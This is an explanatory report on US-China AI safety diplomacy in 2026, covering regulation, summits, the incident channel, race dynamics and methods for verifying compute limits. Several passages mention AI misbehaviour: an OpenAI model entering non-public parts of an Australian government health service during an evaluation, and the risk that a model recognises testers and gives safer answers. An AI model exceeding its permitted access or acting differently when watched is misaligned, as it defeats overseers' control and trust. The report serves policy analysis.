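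China also wants international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships at the conference with 28 countries, mostly developing ones.

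In September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks with the United States would be enough for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has good reason to prefer a large forum, because most developing countries want access to AI more than limits on it. China can offer them cheap models and argue that American export controls hold everyone back.

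### American rules and proposals

The United States has no general federal law that requires a developer to test an AI model before releasing it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that even GPT-5 took less computation than that to train. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. The administration can still intervene in particular cases, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5.

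California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. In December 2025 Trump, who wants a single national policy with few requirements, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

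- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

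A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause all advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats, who won the November elections, may revive some of these bills, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

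In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it, EconoTimes reports. In February 2026, 117 countries approved the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI, and his administration was one of two governments to vote against it. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

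China has far more AI regulation than the United States, but most of it concerns the content models produce for the public. The American bills deal more directly with what the most capable models might do, but none has become law. Neither country has a national law in force that would stop a laboratory from building a model it could not control.

### The same worries, and the same words with different meanings

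Officials in both countries warn of similar dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, lists the possibility that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. A 2025 revision adds the risk that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* (2025) directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or the same kinds of weapons. The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

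Both governments worry about cyberattacks, but each suspects the other of planning them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Both governments have also cited the danger of cyberattacks to justify new or proposed export controls.

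Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals is an easier subject for the two governments, since neither would have to restrain itself. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on countries to work together to prevent terrorists from using AI. But even this aim would lead to a dispute over open-weight models. Terrorists can download the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which in CAISI's tests did not refuse to help build software exploits. An American official who took the Chinese proposal seriously would ask China to stop releasing such models, but they help Chinese laboratories reach foreign customers.

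The two governments also use some of the same words to mean different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political stability as well as for accidents and attacks. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party fails a Chinese safety assessment. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it counted how often they repeated the party's narratives and treated this as a fault. The same answer about Taiwan could therefore pass in one country and fail in the other, so any joint test would have to exclude political questions.

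Chinese proposals define "governance" broadly enough to include fair access to the technology, so Chinese diplomats can present American chip controls as a failure of AI governance. American officials regard the controls as a security measure that should not be discussed in safety talks.

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government continued to use "AI" in its own statement. When American officials report that the leaders discussed super intelligence, they mean only AI.

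### Talks before 2026

Both governments signed the declaration of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It says that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singles out the risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, as well as the difficulty of keeping models in line with human intentions. The signatories resolved to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, but did not promise to test any model or hold one back. On the summit's second day, the United States and its allies agreed with leading AI companies that governments would help to test new models, but China did not take part.

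Two weeks later Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The talks produced no commitments, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

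The two governments cooperated at the United Nations that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries use AI in July. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither of these covered military AI.

Biden and Xi reached the most specific agreement of the period in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement covers only the final decision, so either country could still use AI to detect a missile launch, choose targets or advise the person who decides. The leaders did not define human control or provide any way to verify it. They also said they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

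### The three summits of 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said on the sidelines that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He added that they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, judged that AI had not been a major focus of the meeting. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

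Unlike Bessent, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reports. So each side could tell its own public that it was negotiating from strength, which made it easier for both to attend.

The first session took place in the United States shortly before the Washington summit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and national security officials led the AI talks under Biden, but the officials who negotiate tariffs led this session. They are senior enough to reach an agreement quickly, and they can trade a safety measure for a concession on something else, as Washington has already done with some minor export controls.

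ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements from the September summit. The statements are almost identical, except that they use different names for the technology. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". Neither statement requires anyone to test a model, limit its abilities or share technical information. CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

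Chinese officials left the details for November because time was short, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists three subjects for the next session, citing someone involved in the negotiations.

- The two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control.
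- They should decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to do so.
- They should place the subject in a wider framework that gives China a full part and lets other countries be heard.

Bessent gave the American agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Both agendas cover loss of control, but China's begins with definitions and reporting, while the American one begins with the testing methods that developers use, a field in which American companies and CAISI have more experience.

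Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its new limits on renting chips. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

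Xinhua's official account, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention either agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's security risks and to keep AI "always" under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

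| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Announced as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Announced as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel (September) | Announced | Announced |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September) | Leaders agreed to it | Statement uses "AI" |
| Testing models before release (November) | Bessent expected to exchange methods | Not in the public summary |
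| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Trump said both leaders favoured them | Not mentioned |
| Humans in major military action (Shenzhen) | Bessent said both leaders agreed | Not mentioned |
| Coordination on AI security risks (Shenzhen) | Trump spoke of a shared interest | Xi called for it |

The Chinese omissions do not prove that Trump and Bessent misreported the conversation, because official Chinese accounts of summits are short and mostly give Xi's own positions. Xi may well have agreed in general terms, since his remark about human control is close to what Bessent described. But China can deny having made a commitment that appears only in an American television interview. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a stronger commitment because both governments published it.

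### What human involvement in military action would mean

Describing the military agreement, Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", AsiaOne reports. The first version would cover a small drone that picks its own target. The second might cover only the decision to start a war or launch a large attack, which no government is likely to hand over to a machine.

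Existing policies leave both countries a lot of freedom. A Pentagon directive requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed to ban only weapons that combine five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so countries would give up little by accepting the ban. China could accept Bessent's sentence under its own definition without changing what it does.

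Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to endorse a more detailed text. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. To set a real limit on military AI, the United States and China will have to specify which actions count as major, and whether a human who has a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as involved.

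### The incident channel

The channel is the year's firmest result because both governments announced it, but it is not clear how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was uncertain in September what kinds of incident would justify using it or what notice each side would owe the other. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not said publicly by mid-November who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

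Some officials and commentators compare the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline did not oblige either side to report anything. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. The AI channel has no published equivalent of the 1971 rules. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

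Writing such criteria for AI is harder than for nuclear weapons, because an incident is harder to recognise. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have seen an intrusion into a government system from an American company's computers. Neither government has said whether such an event would call for an alert.

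A government can also report only the incidents it knows about. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents to the state, but no general federal rule requires them to tell Washington. Since November 2025, China's cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious incidents, but the rules may not cover an AI laboratory's internal experiments. To give each other prompt warnings, both governments would first need to require prompt reports from their own companies. For the United States, this would mean new regulation of the kind that Trump resists.

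Chinese officials have also declined to use existing lines of communication at tense moments. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government could be even more reluctant to send an alert about AI, because it would be admitting that it had lost control of a model and might reveal what the model can do.

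No public record shows that either government has used the channel. There is also little record of the dialogue's November session. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the session would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the session as due that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard the leaders' conversation there as the November exchange. If so, it did not settle the questions Chinese officials had put off in September.

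Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's interest in testing before release suggests that American officials might discuss this. They would probably not accept a requirement, since their own government imposes none on American developers. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

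### Scientists and testing institutes

Unofficial talks have gone further than the official ones, partly because the participants cannot bind anyone. Leading researchers from China and the West have met several times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement from Beijing in March 2024, signed by the Canadian computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and by Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, sets out red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about any of this. Officials name the same dangers, but the statement describes them in a form that a laboratory could try to test for.

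Other talks focus on security. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have written a glossary because they found they were using the same words differently. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In October 2026, experts at a Brookings discussion considered practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

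Unofficial talks matter most if officials take up their ideas, but outsiders can rarely tell whether that has happened. Many of the Chinese participants work at institutions that advise the government, so their views probably reach it. The commentary from the account linked to the state broadcaster drew on conversations with people in such talks and described them as more optimistic about cooperation than they had been a few months earlier. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought California could begin building trust with China while the federal government moved slowly. A state cannot make treaties or run a crisis channel, but the two governments could use California's definition of a critical incident as a first draft of their own.

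The two countries' testing bodies have little formal contact. The United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes with nine other members in November 2024, without China. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international exchanges on AI safety. Unlike CAISI, which is part of a government department, the association is a coalition of separate institutions.

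CAISI has nevertheless tested several Chinese models, because their weights are public. Z.ai supplied a prompt for one of those tests, a small example of the technical exchange that Chan recommends. Chinese institutes cannot examine the best American models this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights secret and do not offer their services in China.

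## Whether competing countries can make and check an AI agreement

American and Chinese officials warn of many of the same dangers from AI, but they may still fail to reach an agreement, because each country may do better by racing ahead while the other holds back, and each knows that the other may think the same. The two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other of incidents. A stricter deal, such as a limit on training, would require each side to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

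### Racing as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain the difficulty. Suppose each country either races or shows restraint, which means holding back its most dangerous models until it can control them. The points in this example only illustrate how good each outcome is for a country.

Both countries get 6 points if both show restraint. If only one races, it gains 3 points from its lead and the other loses 3. If either country races, each also loses D points because of the danger this creates. With a small danger, D = 2, the results are as follows, with the American points first.

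| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 7 points by racing and 6 by also showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 1 by showing restraint. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both countries race and get 4 points each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising restraint does not solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking its promise.

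A larger danger, D = 5, changes the game.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | −2, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States prefers restraint if China restrains (6 points against 4). But if China races, the danger exists anyway, and the United States does better to race too (1 against −2). Neither country wants to abandon joint restraint, but neither wants to restrain itself alone. In this game, known as a stag hunt, the decision depends on how likely each thinks the other is to hold back. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if:

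probability that the other restrains > 3 ÷ D

A country needs to be more than 60 per cent confident at D = 5, but only 38 per cent at D = 8. Verification can provide that confidence. At D = 2 the formula gives 150 per cent, so even complete confidence would not be enough.

Checks could still help in the prisoner's dilemma if the two sides face the same choice every month. A country that cheats secretly gets 1 point a month more than under the agreement. Once the other side finds out and races too, the cheating country gets 2 points a month less than under the agreement. Over a year, it comes out ahead only if its cheating stays secret for more than eight months. This deterrent fails if the country believes its head start will become permanent, as some people expect with AI that improves itself.

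The two governments may also disagree about the size of D, since Trump dismisses the threat to humanity that a Communist Party journal has warned about. If one government thinks it is playing the first game, it will race even if the other thinks it is playing the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a near-disaster could change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons.

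### How rivals trade safety for speed

Real developers can also cut their precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

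A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing the race:

leader's safety level = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6, because the second team has less reason to take risks to catch up.

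The table applies the model's formulas to µ = 1, where the weakest possible team could only just catch the strongest by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

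The risk rises with more rivals and more enmity between them. Less obviously, it also rises when rivals know each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. American and Chinese developers are in roughly this position, since public tests rank their models soon after release. It would therefore be safer for an inspection system to reveal whether a developer follows the rules than to reveal how good its next model is.

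The model simplifies a lot by assuming one winner, a disaster equally bad for everyone, and teams that cannot make agreements. The teams also represent developers, not countries. OpenAI's closest rival is usually another American company, so OpenAI may not feel able to slow down even if the United States has a long lead over China.

### What different agreements would require

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | What the checks could expose |
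|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Whether the other reported every serious incident | What its models can do and how its developers lost control of them |
| Keeping humans in nuclear and major military decisions | How command systems and weapons software work in a crisis | War plans and weak points in the chain of command |
| Denying dangerous capabilities to third parties | Results of safety tests and protection of model parameters | Test questions about weapons and gaps in a developer's security |
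| Limiting training | The location of every large cluster and what it computes | Parameters, algorithms, training data and customers' data |

Incident reporting needs the least checking. A country that receives fewer warnings than promised is no worse off than before, and its intelligence services may learn of some incidents the other side did not report.

A commitment to keep humans in charge of military decisions would be hard to verify, since a software update could remove the human's role overnight. Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that negotiators of a past pledge of restraint settled when and where to announce it but did not negotiate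 adherence. Each side already thought restraint was in its own interest, and Brookings suggests the pledge as a model for further understandings.

In the game, restraint was each country's best choice whatever the other did. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point, saying that the human role in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The argument is convincing for a nuclear launch, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. It is weaker for drones or missile defence, where the side that takes humans out of the decision may react faster and win.

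Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists also serves both governments. In May 2026 the two delegations discussed a protocol of best practices for this purpose, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious software flaws that banks and other companies were hurrying to repair. Closed models are harder to test than open-weight ones. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them safer answers, and that testing public products would miss secret uses. If an American laboratory explained to Chinese inspectors how it guards its parameters, it might also reveal weaknesses they could attack.

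### Checking large-scale computing

A limit on training would need the most thorough checks. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out universities and small companies. Few organisations work on that scale. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of leading laboratories in both countries at only about two dozen. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

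- The developer trained and ran its models as it declared.
- Those models passed the required tests.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The country had no hidden data centres.

Anyone trying to cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to check. A perfect audit of a declared data centre is of little use if the same company can train a forbidden model elsewhere.

**Chip registers** are a way to find hidden clusters. Every chip would get a unique number at the factory, and its owners would report each sale, move or loss. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends such numbers to support trial inspections of the largest clusters. A register is fairly practical for new chips because so few factories make them, but it would start with a large gap. ChinaTalk's range for the computing power available to Chinese companies at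 the end of 2025 runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Suppose China hid only 100,000 H100s and ran them for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed:

100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than four times Epoch AI's rough estimate for training GPT-5.

**Satellites and electricity records** could help find such a cluster. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal in one place. Ten sites of 14 megawatts each would be easier to hide. Satellite images helped Epoch AI estimate the size of the Johor campus, but not identify who owned its chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

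**Physical inspection** is possible now. Many of the ideal technical checks do not exist yet, but inspectors with enough access can often do without them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). In the audit of Megaspeed, Nvidia at first could not find more than a third of the chips, which suggests that inspectors would need extensive access. They would also need to know what the chips had computed, because even a complete count would only establish where the chips were.

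**Proofs of training** address that question. As an AI model learns, the developer saves copies of its parameters at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which prevents later changes. The inspectors then pick a few intervals at random. They repeat the training for those intervals on a small cluster that both sides trust, using the declared program and data, and check that it turns one saved copy into the next. If the developer falsified a share f of the intervals and inspectors repeat k of them:

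chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the intervals are falsified, repeating 60 intervals gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false one. For a run of 1,000 intervals, this would take only 6 per cent of the original computing power. The formula assumes that repeating a false interval always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a developer might design data and programs to fool the test. Identical calculations can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch.

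Inspectors could then use **power sensors** to check that the declared work accounts for all of a data centre's activity. They would estimate how much computing the site could have done from its electricity use and compare that with what the developer declared. But a 10 per cent margin of error at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier in under three weeks.

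Baker and colleagues also propose devices that intercept data between chips, and security features inside chips that record what the chips run. Some chips already have related features. But each country would distrust chips the other had made, as China did with the H20. Separate monitoring devices that both governments had vetted would avoid part of this problem, and owners could add some versions to existing chips. Engineers still have to design and manufacture these devices.

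Methods that rely on people are closer to being ready, because governments know how to interview staff, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If 200 employees knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them did. With 20 employees, the chance would be 18 per cent. These figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because a government could choose loyal staff or frighten staff into silence.

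Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers have done much more work. Two governments could start now with declarations, inspections of the largest sites and protection for whistleblowers, which would make a large violation riskier but would not reliably expose it.

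### What the United States and the Soviet Union could check in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they negotiated SALT I, their first agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet government had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, so the two sides relied on what *Domestic frontier AI regulation* calls "national technical means", which included satellites, photographs from aircraft, seismographs and intelligence.

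The negotiators therefore limited things that satellites could count. SALT I froze fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and it also limited missile submarines. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. The two countries also created a commission where officials could raise suspicions privately before making them public.

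SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. An AI agreement that counted only chips or megawatts would have the same weakness. No satellite could have detected the computation DeepSeek saved with its mixture-of-experts design. Negotiators would have to lower any limit on computing power as methods improved, or test the finished models as well.

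Inspectors gained much better access 15 years later, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty followed a major change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. AI is developing so quickly that if proper inspection of an AI agreement also took 15 years to arrange, it might come too late.

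A data centre is also harder to inspect than a missile silo because it may hold commercial secrets and private messages as well as military work. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and American AI companies would have at least as much to lose.

### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

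Supporters of the controls believe a clear American lead leaves more time for caution and gives Washington something to bargain with. According to Lawder, Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think China would discuss AI with the United States if China were ahead. Harding urges Trump to preserve American leverage on technology and to reject any agreement that weakens controls on chips or chipmaking machines. Harding also advises officials to be sceptical of guardrails nobody can verify or enforce.

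Critics say denying China chips makes every safety proposal look like an attempt to hold China back. Many in China see the American approach to AI as an exclusive system meant to contain the country's development, according to China-US Focus. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could also be used for containment, according to a commentary in Jewish World Review. In July Xi called for human control of AI while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, asks Washington not to treat every part of AI governance as technological containment.

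Both arguments fit into the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*. Export controls make the leader safer if they lengthen its lead and less safe if they increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, so the formula cannot settle the dispute, but it does show why an estimate of the lead alone is not enough to judge how the controls affect safety.

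Critics also doubt how much of a lead the controls provide. Lawfare argues that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions, and that the restrictions may have sped this up. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls on hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, and Chinese laboratories would still value a concession on chips, even if Beijing has been reluctant to let H200s in.

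The history of SALT partly supports each side. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, the Soviet Union rejected President Lyndon Johnson's proposal for a freeze, which would have made its inferiority permanent. It accepted a freeze in 1972, after overtaking the United States in land-based launchers. China might likewise refuse a limit on AI training that left it permanently behind. But Soviet leaders also wanted to restrain American missile defences, which were technically more advanced, and this gave Washington leverage in the SALT negotiations.

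The most practical objection to export controls is that they make an AI agreement harder to verify. They encourage Chinese companies to buy smuggled chips and conceal who supplied them. They also push chip production from TSMC, whose records American officials can request, to Huawei and SMIC, whose records they cannot. An agreement that limited AI training would depend on China declaring these chips, and might have to include a promise not to punish the smugglers and suppliers. Supporters of the controls can answer that China would have built its own chip factories anyway, and that with fewer chips in total, it has less to hide.

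### What happened in 2026

The resumption of AI talks in 2026 is only weak evidence that pressure works. The United States had eased its policy on the H200 before the Beijing summit in May. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists this among the steps that had reduced tensions between the two countries over the previous six months. The incident channel followed in September, before the large new restrictions on renting chips. When officials met in Geneva in 2024, the United States was already ahead and tightening its controls, and those talks produced no commitments. An American lead may make China more willing to talk, but it has not been enough for an agreement.

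The critics' prediction also needs qualification. After BIS released the rental rule on 16 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said it ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Yet Xi met Trump two days later and called for coordination on AI's security risks, and Beijing kept its pause on the gallium ban.

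The two governments seem to have kept these subjects partly separate. The trade board they agreed on in May appears to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Bessent described the approach openly in New York, where he called for cooperation on shared risks while warning against "illusions" about the countries' differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Each of these steps requires little sacrifice or trust.

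Mistrust has done more visible damage among researchers and companies. In spring 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, appeared to ban Chinese participants because of American sanctions. It reversed the decision after four days and apologised, but an influential Chinese science association still refused to count papers accepted by the conference as achievements, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Tsinghua CISS describes a similar exchange over software, in which American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Joint testing would depend on many of the same researchers and companies.

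Export controls have so far neither stopped the two governments from making modest promises nor persuaded either to accept a burdensome limit. The events of 2026 do not directly show whether the controls would block a serious agreement, because neither government has publicly proposed one.

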